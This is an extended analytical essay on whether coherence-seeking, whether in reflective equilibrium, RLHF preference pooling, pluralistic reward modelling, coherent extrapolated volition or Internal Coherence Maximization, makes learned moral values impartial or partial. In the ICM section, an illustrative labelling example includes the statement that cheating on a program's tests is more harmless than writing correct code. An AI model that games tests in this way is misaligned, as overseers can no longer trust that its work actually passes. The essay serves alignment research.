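3. The program removes A from the theory, because the gain in systematicity now outweighs the loss of fit.
4. The person gives up A as well. This raises account by 1/49 and lowers faithfulness by 3/49, so it happens only because account has more than three times the weight of faithfulness.

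The partial judgment A remains for a while as an exception and then disappears. But step 1 was a tie, which the program broke at random. If the tie had gone the other way, the same steps would have removed the judgments that only "everyone counts equally" implies, and the person would have ended up with "parents should put their own children first".

The process reached the highest possible score in all four of the researchers' examples. They then ran it from 500 random sets of starting commitments, and 95% of the runs reached that score. Of these, 75% were full equilibria, in which the theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else. When they kept the original examples and varied the weights at random 500 times, the figures were 88% and 65%.

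The process is good at finding a simple theory that fits, but nothing in the scoring favours impartial content. Critics often call reflective equilibrium too conservative, and Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the weights. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) tested the model and three variants under a much wider range of conditions. The results depended so heavily on details such as the weights and the number of sentences that Freivogel and Cacean could draw no general conclusions about how well the models perform. They also looked for better measures of systematicity, because the original formula gives any theory with a single principle the top score of 1, however little follows from it.

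People who all follow the method may still disagree. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled a community in which every member was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and found it surprisingly difficult to get the community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

### When simplicity decides

A simpler example, without the faithfulness term, shows the role of simplicity more clearly. Suppose Mara makes ten judgments about whom to help. The principle "help whoever needs it most, counting everyone equally" fits eight of them. In the other two, she favours her child and her elderly father over strangers whose needs are slightly greater. A partial theory that adds one principle for children and another for parents fits all ten.

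Let fit be the share of judgments that a theory matches, and let simplicity be 1 divided by the number of principles. If fit has a weight of w and simplicity has the remaining 1 − w, the scores are:

- Equal-weight principle: 0.8w + (1 − w)
- Partial theory: w + (1 − w)/3

The partial theory wins if 0.2w is greater than ⅔(1 − w), where w is the weight on fit. This happens when w is above 10/13, or about 77%. If fit and simplicity count equally, the equal-weight principle wins by 0.90 to 0.67. If fit gets 90% of the weight, the partial theory wins by 0.93 to 0.82.

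If the data are reversed, "favour your own" fits eight of Mara's ten judgments. In the other two, she gives an antibiotic to a dying stranger instead of using it for her child's mild infection, and she refuses to give her brother a job for which someone else is better qualified. A theory with one extra principle for emergencies and another for hiring fits all ten. The arithmetic is the same as before, so "favour your own" wins unless fit gets more than about 77% of the weight. The preference for simplicity now supports partiality, even when that means giving the antibiotic to the child instead of the dying stranger.

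The equal-weight principle is as simple as "favour your own". But if it fits only the two exceptions, it scores 0.2w + (1 − w), which is lower than the score for "favour your own" whenever fit has any weight.

The simple rule that fits most judgments depends partly on which questions people are asked. A researcher who asks only about kidney patients who are strangers, as in the studies of unstable answers, gives people no chance to favour their families. A researcher who asks about bedtime stories and school fees will mostly collect judgments that fit the rule "favour your own". A learner that prefers simple theories could therefore become impartial or partial depending on which researcher supplied its data.

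The 77% threshold also depends on how we score simplicity. If we use the squared formulas from Beisbart and colleagues and count only the ten judgments, the equal-weight principle loses (2/10)² = 0.04 on fit and the partial theory loses the same amount on simplicity. The threshold then falls to 50%.

Mara could even turn her partial theory into a single principle: "Help whoever needs it most, after multiplying your child's needs by three and your father's by two." If this fits all ten judgments, it beats the equal-weight principle whenever fit counts at all. Beisbart and colleagues limit such principles by fixing the list of sentences in advance, and suggest leaving complicated principles off it. But whoever writes the list must decide whether Mara's multipliers are too complicated, and that decision could determine whether the result is impartial.

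### The case for a few principles

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *Future-proof ethics* for deriving moral views from a small number of principles. He wants to make decisions that will still look good after a great deal of moral progress. Common sense has a bad record, since it once included support for slavery and for denying women the vote. He thinks our intuitions are sometimes distorted, for example by a bias toward helping people like us. We can't scrutinise every intuition, but we can examine a few principles closely and choose ones that seem unlikely to be distorted.

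Karnofsky compares fitting principles to moral judgments with science and law. The law of gravitation predicts much better than guesswork how unfamiliar objects will fall, and written laws leave less room for a judge's moods and personal interests. But written laws can still favour families, as many inheritance laws do by putting a dead person's children ahead of strangers.

Karnofsky reaches impartial conclusions because of the principles he chooses. One is that ethics should be based on the needs and wants of others instead of one's own preferences. He thinks Harsanyi's work shows that this principle leads to a form of utilitarianism with consistent weights for different benefits and harms. Another is that any being that can feel pleasure or suffering counts. But consistent weights don't have to be equal. Someone who sees parental love as an insight instead of a distortion could keep it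 in their ethics and be just as systematic.

In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *future proof ethics*, one commenter says Roman Catholic ethics is also a system of rules that believers are supposed to follow even when the conclusions feel wrong. The same commenter calls Karnofsky's argument circular, because we need moral standards to decide that past changes were progress.

Karnofsky points out that the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham called for the abolition of slavery and equal rights for women well before most people accepted either. Another commenter offers a counterexample in James Fitzjames Stephen, a utilitarian judge who attacked John Stuart Mill's defence of women's rights. The commenter wonders whether the utilitarians who were ahead of their time are remembered because their ideas won.

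Karnofsky also has reservations about utilitarianism. He applies it to questions such as where to donate, but keeps separate personal rules against deceiving people and breaking promises.

### Too much trust in intuitions, or in principles?

Singer thinks reflective equilibrium gives existing intuitions too much authority. In his example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people would divert it onto a track where it would kill one person, but would not push a large person off a footbridge to stop it. Singer thinks people judge the cases differently because our ancestors experienced violence at close range, so pushing someone provokes a strong emotional response, while pulling a switch does not. He sees no moral importance in this difference, so he sees little point in looking for a principle that fits both judgments.

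Singer's evolutionary argument against favouring families would also be a reason to discount the eight judgments that fit "favour your own". But then Mara would move toward impartiality mainly because of a claim about which judgments to trust, rather than the fit between principles and judgments.

Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium reply that Mara can treat Singer's evolutionary explanation as a background theory and revise her judgments in light of it. Singer answers that a method flexible enough to absorb every objection is "close to vacuous". T. M. Scanlon agrees that the method is nearly empty, but thinks it does rule out declaring a class of judgments justified, or discarding one, before the process begins. On his view, Mara could not treat her partial judgments as beyond question, and Singer could not discard them in advance.

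This openness has a drawback. According to the encyclopedia, someone with an unshakeable commitment to killing at random might still hold it in equilibrium, much as the ideally coherent Caligula keeps his taste for torture. The equilibrium an ordinary person reaches may also be arbitrary. In a study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, cited in the encyclopedia, the order and framing of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments, and reflection didn't reduce the effect. Mara might reach a different equilibrium if she thought about a drowning stranger before thinking about her child.

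Moral particularists distrust the principles instead. They deny that any set of principles covers every situation, because what matters in one case may not matter in the same way in another. Mara has a reason to give a girl medicine if the girl is her daughter, but that is no reason to give her a higher exam mark. When "help whoever needs it most" fails to fit two of Mara's judgments, a particularist sees no need to correct the judgments, because something else may have mattered in those cases.

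In the scoring example, this amounts to giving simplicity no weight, so Mara keeps all ten judgments in both versions, including the two partial ones in the original and the two impartial ones in the reversed version. Particularism therefore preserves both partial and impartial exceptions.

Particularists can still be consistent, because judgments about different cases usually don't contradict one another. The index of Rawls's later book *Political Liberalism* even defines reflective equilibrium in a way that would suit them. The definition requires a person's judgments to agree with one another at every level of generality, but doesn't mention principles. If people became more impartial when they looked for a few simple principles, but not when they only removed contradictions, the cause would probably be systematicity rather than consistency.

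Critics ask what a particularist could learn from one case that would help with the next. A child who learns to be generous seems to acquire something general that she can use later. Particularists reply that she learns to notice what matters in each situation. A system that learned from Mara's judgments in this way would still need some sense of which cases are alike. It would learn something quite different if it grouped Mara's sick daughter with other sick children rather than with the rest of Mara's family.

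### Reading AI training as reflective equilibrium

Brophy (2025) argues in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* that developers of language models already follow something like wide reflective equilibrium. On this reading, the text a model first learns from supplies unfiltered moral judgments, and people's rankings of its answers supply considered ones. The model's learned tendencies serve as principles, while written guidelines and general knowledge serve as background theories. Testers who try to provoke harmful answers are looking for counterexamples.

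Brophy pays most attention to Constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic. A model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles, called a constitution, and then trains on feedback from an AI system that applies the same principles. Brophy objected in May 2025 that this method changed the answers to fit the constitution but left the constitution fixed. Brophy proposes scoring how well a model's judgments, principles and background theories agree, and having people reconsider the constitution when conflicts persist.

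Brophy acknowledges that the comparison has limits. A model's outputs aren't beliefs, and the designers do the reflecting, not the model. Companies mainly want safe behaviour, whereas philosophers use reflective equilibrium to find justified moral beliefs.

A model trained on a fixed constitution could become both more coherent and more impartial without one causing the other. If the constitution said that everyone counts equally, training would push the model toward equal treatment even if most of the judgments it had learned were partial, whereas a constitution that put the user's family first would push it toward partiality.

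For models that give moral advice, Brophy recommends checking whether their judgments cohere, whether they reason in a humanly plausible way, and whether their answers are compatible with fair, impartial procedures. The third check would be unnecessary if coherence guaranteed impartiality. Brophy also suggests that a lack of emotion may protect models from some partiality, but a model can learn partial judgments from human writing without feeling anything.

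The paper reports no experiments, so it leaves open whether this kind of training changes how much a model favours some people over others. Researchers could test this by training copies of the same model on the same judgments, giving some an impartial constitution and others a partial one, and letting half of each group revise their constitution. They could then measure each copy's favouritism before and after training. If coherence itself pushes values toward impartiality, the copies that start with a partial constitution should become less partial when they are free to revise it.

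## What happens to partiality when many people's judgments are pooled?

Developers usually train AI systems on the judgments of many people. Pooling these judgments means fitting one set of values to all of them. This can produce impartial values even if every person is partial and perfectly consistent.

Suppose a thousand parents have one child each, and each parent weights their own child at 100 and every other child at 1. Ana gets 100 from her mother and 1 from each of the other 999 parents, for a total of 1,099. Every other child gets the same total. A learner that adds up the weights will therefore treat the thousand children equally, even though each parent favors their own child.

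The favouritism can also disappear if the learner sees only choices. Asked whether to save Ana or Ben, Ana's mother picks Ana and Ben's father picks Ben. If the other 998 parents pick at random, each child gets about 500 votes. A learner that records the children's names but not who is choosing will see contradictory answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that standard training methods treat the people who give feedback as interchangeable, and their disagreements as noise around a shared view. On that reading, people value Ana and Ben equally and sometimes make mistakes. But neither parent made a mistake or contradicted themselves, and their answers look contradictory only because the learner dropped the speaker's identity.

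The wording of the options matters too. If the question had been whether to save "your own child" or "a stranger's child", all thousand parents would have given the same answer. Their answers would not have contradicted each other, and the learner would have learned to put the speaker's own child first.

Pooled totals are also lower for children who have no parent among the raters. An orphan would get 1 from each of the thousand parents, for a total of 1,000, which is only 9% less than Ana's. But if there were ten parents, each of their children would total 109 and the orphan would total 10.

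### When loyalties don't cancel out

The thousand totals are equal because every child has exactly one parent among the raters. Larger groups rarely divide so evenly. Suppose 70 raters belong to group A and 30 to group B, and each rater gives members of their own group a weight of 2 and members of the other group a weight of 1. The average weights are:

- Group A: (70 × 2 + 30 × 1) / 100 = 1.7
- Group B: (70 × 1 + 30 × 2) / 100 = 1.3

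The pooled values still favour A, by about 1.3 to 1. Pooling has also changed the kind of partiality. The raters may all have held the agent-relative view "favour your own group", but the learner ends up with the fixed-group view "favour A".

Averages also depend on how strongly people feel. If the 30 members of B weighted their own group at 10, the averages would be 1.7 for A and 3.7 for B, so the pooled values would favour the minority. If we first rescale each rater's two weights to add up to 1, so that nobody gains influence by using bigger numbers, the averages are almost equal, at about 0.49 for A and 0.51 for B. As with Harsanyi's theorem, adding people's values together requires a way to compare them, and here the amount of favouritism that remains depends on which way we choose.

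### Turning votes into scores

A learner rarely has access to anyone's weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, raters pick the better of two answers. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

The usual way to get scores from choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option *a* a score u(a), and assumes that people choose *a* over *b* with probability

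e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

Two options with equal scores each win half the time, and an option that scores one point higher than its rival wins about 73% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most likely.

Suppose the hundred raters choose between saving one person from A and one person from B. They all vote for their own group, so A wins by 70 to 30. The fitted model gives odds of 7 to 3, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.85. A designer who mistook these odds for an exchange rate would value one member of A at about 2.3 members of B, a more partial rate than any rater accepts. The odds would be the same if everyone weighted their own group at 1.01 or at 1,000, because the votes would be the same. Varying the numbers of people would reveal more about how strongly raters favor their own group. For example, all hundred would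 save three people from B over one from A.

Further training can make a system almost always choose an answer that scores only modestly higher than the alternative. Halpern and colleagues give a formula for the ideal case, in which the probability of an answer after training is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(βr). Here r is the answer's score and β is how hard the training pushes toward high scores. Suppose "save the person from A" and "save the person from B" start out equally likely, and the trained system saves the person from A 70% of the time when β is 1. When β is 5, it does so almost 99% of the time.

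### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as information that affects people's answers but that the learner doesn't receive, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater was following. The paper proves that when context is hidden, a Bradley–Terry model trained on those answers ranks any number of options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of the vote against the others.

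The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give any option any score. At the best fit, the model's predicted average share of wins for each option equals the actual share. Since the predicted share always rises with the score, options that win more often must have higher scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with restating the result for RLHF. *Differential Voting* (2026) notes that with only one pair of options, the model gives the higher score to the one the majority prefers.

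With more options, the Borda count tends to reward compromises, which can help impartial policies, but a partial policy can still win. Suppose the 70 members of A most want a policy of "A first", while the 30 members of B like it least. The alternatives are equal treatment starting today and equal treatment starting tomorrow, and everyone prefers today. "A first" gets 70% of the vote against each alternative, so it averages 70%. Equal treatment today gets 30% against "A first" and 100% against equal treatment tomorrow, so it averages 65% and loses.

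The winner changes when we add equal treatment starting in two days, which everyone likes even less. "A first" still averages 70%, but equal treatment today now averages (30 + 100 + 100) / 3, or about 77%. The pooled values have switched from partial to impartial although nobody changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues warn about this sensitivity to near-copies because language models produce many versions of the same answer, and the number of versions often depends on chance in sampling.

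Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If the members of A pretended to prefer both delayed policies to equal treatment today, the average for equal treatment today would fall to 30%. The one-day delay would average about 67%, and "A first" would win again.

Many developers record only which answer the majority preferred in each comparison, so the 70–30 split is lost before they fit the model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this procedure produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. "A first" wins all of its contests, no matter how many delayed policies we add.

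Pooled values can also neglect a group that nobody dislikes. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to university. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for their studies. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 10. The average benefit of mentioning it is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but users vote four to one against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

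Changing the formula can't fully solve this problem, because Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. But they found that the Bradley–Terry ranking matches the average when differences between people affect every option in the same random way. The thousand parents come close to meeting this condition, since every child is the favourite equally often, but groups of 70 and 30 do not. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to strong feelings could be dangerous, because it would favour people with extreme preferences.

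A learner can at least detect that people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. They tested it on chatbot data in which some raters had judged how helpful the answers were and others how harmless. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A designer who saw such a drop would know that something was missing from the data, but not whether it was the raters' families, nationalities or instructions.

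### Learning several sets of values

A learner could keep the two groups' values separate instead of averaging them. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) sort people into clusters with similar preferences and learn one set of weights for each. They assume that people mostly agree on what each value means and differ in how much it matters to them.

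The researchers judge the result by its representativeness, which is how well each person's assigned weights match that person's choices, and its conciseness, which is how much the two most similar clusters differ. In the example of A and B, one set of values favouring A would match 70% of the votes. Two sets would match all of them, and the clusters would disagree about every choice between the groups. So far the researchers have tested their method only on simulated societies.

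Clusters work less well for the parents, because each parent has a different favourite and a learner given only the children's names would need a thousand clusters. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a more compact method called low-rank reward modelling. The learner first finds a few scoring functions that all raters share, then gives each rater a personal mix of them, which it can estimate from very few comparisons. This works when people's differences follow a few broad patterns, but the parents' weights don't, so a handful of functions that take only names as input can't give each parent a separate favourite.

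These methods also need some way to link judgments from the same person. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that a learner can't identify the hidden types of rater in a mixed group from pairwise choices alone, and needs rankings of at least three answers.

### Recording who is choosing

Researchers can recover a good deal of partiality if they know who made each choice. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) had people choose repeatedly between two ways of paying themselves and another participant. Each payoff was a random number from 1 to 5, so the choices covered many trade-offs. Most people gave the stranger's payoff some weight but weighted their own about nine times as heavily. If the researchers had recorded only the payoffs to "player 1" and "player 2", without recording who chose, and each player had been equally likely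 to be the chooser, this self-interest would have cancelled out like the parents' favouritism.

A learner that has only people's identities can't use rater 17's preference for Ana to predict what rater 1,001 will do. But if the data also include family relationships, such as Ana being rater 17's daughter, one rule fits all thousand parents: the chooser's own child gets a weight of 100 and any other child a weight of 1. When the system acts for Mara, it can look up who her child is and apply the rule.

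In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) use choices and demonstrations to learn how much weight each individual gives to different values. They tested the method in simulations of firefighting and choosing a driving route. It learns weights for values rather than for people, so it could learn that someone favours their own child only if the description of each choice included the relationship.

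### Kleiman-Weiner's model of moral learning

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum's *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (2017) models how children learn morality. The model has six relationships built in that affect how much one person values another: being the same person, being kin, belonging to the same group, both being people, having a direct relationship of mutual help, and belonging to the same wider cooperative community. A moral theory is a set of weights on these relationships. How much one person values another is the sum of the weights of all the relationships they share, plus any personal attachment that the theory doesn't explain.

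Suppose Mara gives kin a weight of 0.5, her group 0.3 and all people 0.2. Her child is in all three categories and so counts for 1.0, while a neighbour counts for 0.5 and a stranger abroad for 0.2. A father abroad with the same weights would value his own child at 1.0 and Mara's at 0.2. The learner can infer the weights from a few people's choices and then predict how a parent will treat a child when neither was in its data. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied this approach to people's judgments about self-driving cars.

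The learner also has to choose its own weights, and the model gives it two motives. One is external alignment, which moves its weights toward those of people it values, beginning with a caregiver. This pools judgments but preserves favouritism, because it averages the weights people place on relationships instead of those they place on named people. If one parent gives kin a weight of 0.6 and another gives 0.4, the average is 0.5. Averaging the thousand parents' weights in the same way would produce the view each of them already holds, that one's own child counts for 100.

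The other motive is internal alignment, a drive for consistency in which the learner adjusts its weights to fit its feelings about particular people as closely as possible. Suppose a girl gives her group a weight of 0.8 and all people 0.2, so members of her group count for 1.0 and outsiders for 0.2. She then befriends an outsider and values him at 0.8. If the only people she knows are one member of her group, this friend and one other outsider, the weights that minimise the squared errors are 0.5 for her group and 0.5 for all people. The other outsider's value rises from 0.2 to 0.5, although her feelings about him haven't changed. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare this to Huckleberry Finn, whose friendship with Jim, a man escaping slavery, conflicts with the racial attitudes Huck grew up with.

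Hatred has the opposite effect. Suppose the girl starts with weights of 0.2 for her group and 0.8 for all people, and then comes to value one outsider at only 0.2. The best-fitting weights are again 0.5 and 0.5, so the value she places on the other outsider falls from 0.8 to 0.5. She could also remove the conflict without changing her weights. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues imagine a father with homophobic views who discovers that his child is gay. He might come to value gay people more, but he might also love his child less, or redefine his group to include his child.

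The researchers simulated how values could change over generations in a society of 20 people in two groups, who mostly valued their kin and their own group. In each generation, some learners formed a new attachment to someone besides their caregiver. With random attachments, values hardly changed when 5% of learners formed one. At 15%, values shifted completely to impartial principles after many generations, and at 25%, impartial principles dominated after three. When people mostly formed attachments to those they already met often, impartial principles took about ten generations to dominate, even at the 25% rate.

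Without internal alignment, the circle of concern did not change significantly, however many attachments people formed. So in this model, widening the circle requires the drive for consistency. But the new attachments in these simulations were all positive, and about half of the random ones were between members of different groups. The model also includes "all people" among its principles from the start, so learners have an impartial principle to move toward. When the researchers gave a single learner hatreds instead of positive attachments, the same drive narrowed the circle.

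Under friendlier conditions, a society that started out impartial stayed that way even when people formed most of their new attachments within their own group. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this a "moral ratchet". People who already value everyone don't have to change their principles when they grow fond of a neighbour.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that a very powerful AI work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would then pool these wishes and act on the ones that agree.

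"Coherent" here mainly refers to agreement between people. Yudkowsky calls inconsistency within one person "muddle", and muddled wishes count for less. His proposal also considers how strongly people feel, which a Bradley–Terry model does not. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

If the thousand parents still loved their own children most after this reflection, they would disagree about whom to save first, and the AI would have no shared wish to act on there. They might still agree that every child should have medicine, or that parents should be free to put their own children first. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, says the AI should leave people alone where their wishes don't agree, as with pizza toppings. So the parents could stay partial even if the AI favoured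 nobody's child.

Some impartiality comes from the design itself. Arbital's version gives every living person equal weight, and Yudkowsky argues that people can't expect designers to follow advice that favours the adviser by name. In one of his thought experiments, al-Qaeda programmers building such an AI ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew building one. They can't expect him to consult only Muslims, so they advise him to consult everyone, and then follow the same advice themselves. This resembles universalisability, but the argument is about whose wishes to include and doesn't make the wishes themselves impartial.

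Arbital discusses this gap as the "selfish bastards" problem. Perhaps 90% of people, however well informed, would approve of a world in which they could own artificial people and hurt them. The victims would have no vote, like the orphan with no parent among the raters. Arbital suggests allowing a veto based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. After a veto, the AI would repeat the process without any parts of people's decision-making that would disregard others if given unchecked power. The proposal therefore adds concern for others as a separate requirement.

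Animals have no vote either, but Arbital expects that a small minority who strongly opposed cruelty could protect them, because few people would gain much from hurting them. A commenter on Arbital's page objects that equal weight for living people is only one possible rule. A rich person might want to weight people by their current influence, and someone with many children might want to include future generations. Someone has to choose a rule before the pooling begins, so the AI can't choose it by finding out what the pool agrees on.

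## What does training for consistency do to a model's moral judgments?

A language model that has learned from many people's judgments will usually contradict itself, much as they do. Consistency training fine-tunes the model so that its answers to related questions agree. It can work without human labels because contradictions can be found by comparing the answers. But each method needs a way to choose which answers to change, and that choice affects how partial the model becomes.

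### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It starts with a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, and a set of unlabelled claims. It searches for true-or-false labels that predict one another without contradicting one another, and developers then fine-tune the model on those labels. The score for a set of labels D is

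U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D).

P(D) is mutual predictability. To calculate it, the program hides one label, shows the model all the others, and records the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every label and adds up the results. I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets how much predictability matters compared with contradictions. The search runs as follows:

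1. Give random labels to a few claims (eight is often enough) and repair any contradictions among them.
2. Pick another claim, preferably an unlabelled one that is logically related to claims with labels.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of all the other labels.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and keep the pair with the highest score.
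5. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, usually reject it, and reject such changes more often as the search goes on.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements: (1) lying is more harmless than honesty, (2) honesty is more harmless than lying, (3) cheating on the tests that check a program is more harmless than writing correct code, and (4) writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests. Statements 1 and 2 can't both be true, and neither can 3 and 4. Suppose the model gives each label the probability in the second column when it sees the other three:

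| Labels for statements 1–4 | Probability of each label | P(D) | I(D) | Score if α = 1 | Score if α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 | −102.2 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.82 | −240.8 |
| All true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 | −14.3 |

The last row has two contradictory pairs, and the formula counts each pair in both orders, so I(D) is 4. If α is 1, the first row scores highest, and the model learns that honesty and correct code are more harmless. But Wen and colleagues usually set α to 50, and then the all-true row scores highest, because identical labels are easy to predict. They found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so step 4 repairs them directly. Once the all-true row is gone, the first row scores highest at either value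 of α.

Checking for contradictions eliminates only the last row. The second row, which prefers lying and cheating, has no contradictions either, but it ranks below the first because the pretrained model predicts it less well.

We can replace the four statements with ones about partiality. Statement 1 becomes "a parent should help her own child before a stranger in slightly greater need", statement 3 makes the same claim about a brother, and statements 2 and 4 are the opposites of 1 and 3. The first row now puts need first, and the second puts family first. Both rows do equally well on the check for contradictions, so the result depends on their predictability scores. If the model gives each need-first label a probability of 0.7 and each family-first label 0.8, the scores are −1.43 and −0.89, so family comes first. A model with the two probabilities reversed would put need first.

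Wen and colleagues also tested how much each part of the score contributes. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, removing the logical check worsened the results only moderately. On Alpaca, where the task is to pick the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot answers, the check was essential because without it the search almost always gave every claim the same label. They conclude that mutual predictability contributes most to ICM's success and that the logical check mainly prevents this uniform labeling.

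An older method, Contrast-Consistent Search, looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity that satisfies simple logical constraints, but it doesn't require answers to predict one another. It reached 63% accuracy on TruthfulQA, compared with about 91% for ICM and 92% for training on the correct labels. In another test, five people guessed which of two blog posts a man had written. Their guesses were perfectly consistent, but only 60% of those on the test set were correct. Avoiding contradictions contributed little to accuracy in either case, so we should not expect it to settle moral questions by itself.

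ICM also fails when the pretrained model has no strong notion of the concept the developers want. Wen and colleagues created pairs of poems, labeled the one that mentioned the sun as better, and asked the model which poem was better without telling it the rule. ICM did no better than guessing. For the same reason, it could not discover that Mara values her own child as much as three strangers. It might find a widely shared view about parents and children, but Mara would have to supply her own exchange rate.

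Other difficulties may matter more in practice. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets around three realistic challenges for such methods and found that no technique reliably did well on them.

### What happened on moral questions

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to moral judgments, using four openly available models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: two versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and OLMo2 13B. Their first dataset was a sample of 2,024 claims from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of ordinary people's judgments on matters such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. ICM's labels agreed with the human ones at least 81% of the time for every model. They agreed more often than labels from the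 chatbot versions of the same models, and about as often as labels from models fine-tuned on human labels.

The second dataset, ETHICS, contains short scenarios sorted by type of moral reasoning. Alizadeh and colleagues used 1,024 from each of four types. On everyday moral judgments, ICM raised accuracy from 65% to 86% for the smaller Llama model and from 67% to 96% for Mistral. It helped less with utilitarian comparisons of how pleasant two situations are, where the Llama model improved from 52% to 60% and Mistral from 49% to 60%.

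Higher accuracy here means closer agreement with the people who supplied the labels. If most of them think a parent should put her own child first, a model becomes more accurate by giving the same answer. The improvement therefore shows that pretrained models contain a good deal of information about common moral opinion, but it doesn't show whether ICM made their judgments more impartial.

The third test bears more directly on favouritism. It combines 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 claims, such as "women have the right to equal pay". The researchers counted an error whenever a model failed to affirm a group's rights. The average error rates were 11.97% for the pretrained models, 9.85% for the chatbots and 4.1% for ICM's labels. The improvements for race and socioeconomic status were among the largest, and those for religion,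 sexual orientation and gender identity were the smallest. The researchers did not fine-tune models on ICM's labels for this test, so the ICM results describe only the labels themselves.

The structure of the test may explain much of the drop, because the right answer is the same for every group. Suppose a model says that 200 groups have the right to a fair trial and 13 don't. The 200 "true" labels make "true" easier to predict for the other 13, so ICM will tend to change those to "true" as well. If the model had started by denying the right to 200 groups, ICM would tend to take it away from the other 13, which would also treat every group equally.

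Some of the errors may not be moral errors. "Homeless people are equal before the law" can be read as a description of the world, in which case labeling it false may accurately reflect discrimination. All the models made fewer errors on statements that people *should* have a right. Alizadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have learned human aspirations against bias, but it also suggests that the original wording mixed facts with values.

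None of the paper's example items involves a choice between a relative and a stranger. One ETHICS item mentions a younger brother, but he appears in both situations the model has to compare. The human-rights items can reveal fixed-group partiality, such as denying refugees a right that other people have. But someone can affirm every group's rights and still save one compatriot instead of two foreigners, and Mara can agree that every child has a right to life and still give the antibiotic to her own. So the drop in errors is evidence of more equal treatment of named groups, but it doesn't show how the models would weigh one person's life against another's, or whether they would favour a user's family.

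### Coherence relative to a prior

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that a model can become more accurate by training on its own answers because the prior, usually the pretrained model, supplies the missing information. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the prior gives to the whole set. To calculate it, we add up the log probability of each answer given the answers before it. ICM, a closely related method, predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

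Their example is about which sauces people put on burgers and fries, but the same numbers can describe moral views. Suppose we ask a model how many strangers a person's child is worth, and how many strangers a person's brother is worth. The prior gives these probabilities to each pair of answers:

| | Brother worth 1 | Brother worth 2 | Brother worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Child worth 1** | 30% | 0% | 0% |
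| **Child worth 3** | 0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| **Child worth 5** | 0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

For the child alone, 3 and 5 each have a probability of 35%, so either is more likely than the impartial answer. But the most probable *pair* is the impartial one. Its coherence is log₂ 0.30, or about −1.74, while each partial pair scores log₂ 0.175, or about −2.51. Maximising coherence would therefore make the model impartial, even though partial views have a total prior probability of 70%.

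The impartial pair wins because there is only one way to value everyone equally but many ways to favour one's family. This could push learned values toward impartiality whenever partial people disagree about how much favouritism is right. But the effect depends on how finely the questions divide the answers. If the only options were "equal" and "family first", the partial 70% would all choose "family first" and win. They would also win if they all agreed that a child is worth three strangers and a brother two.

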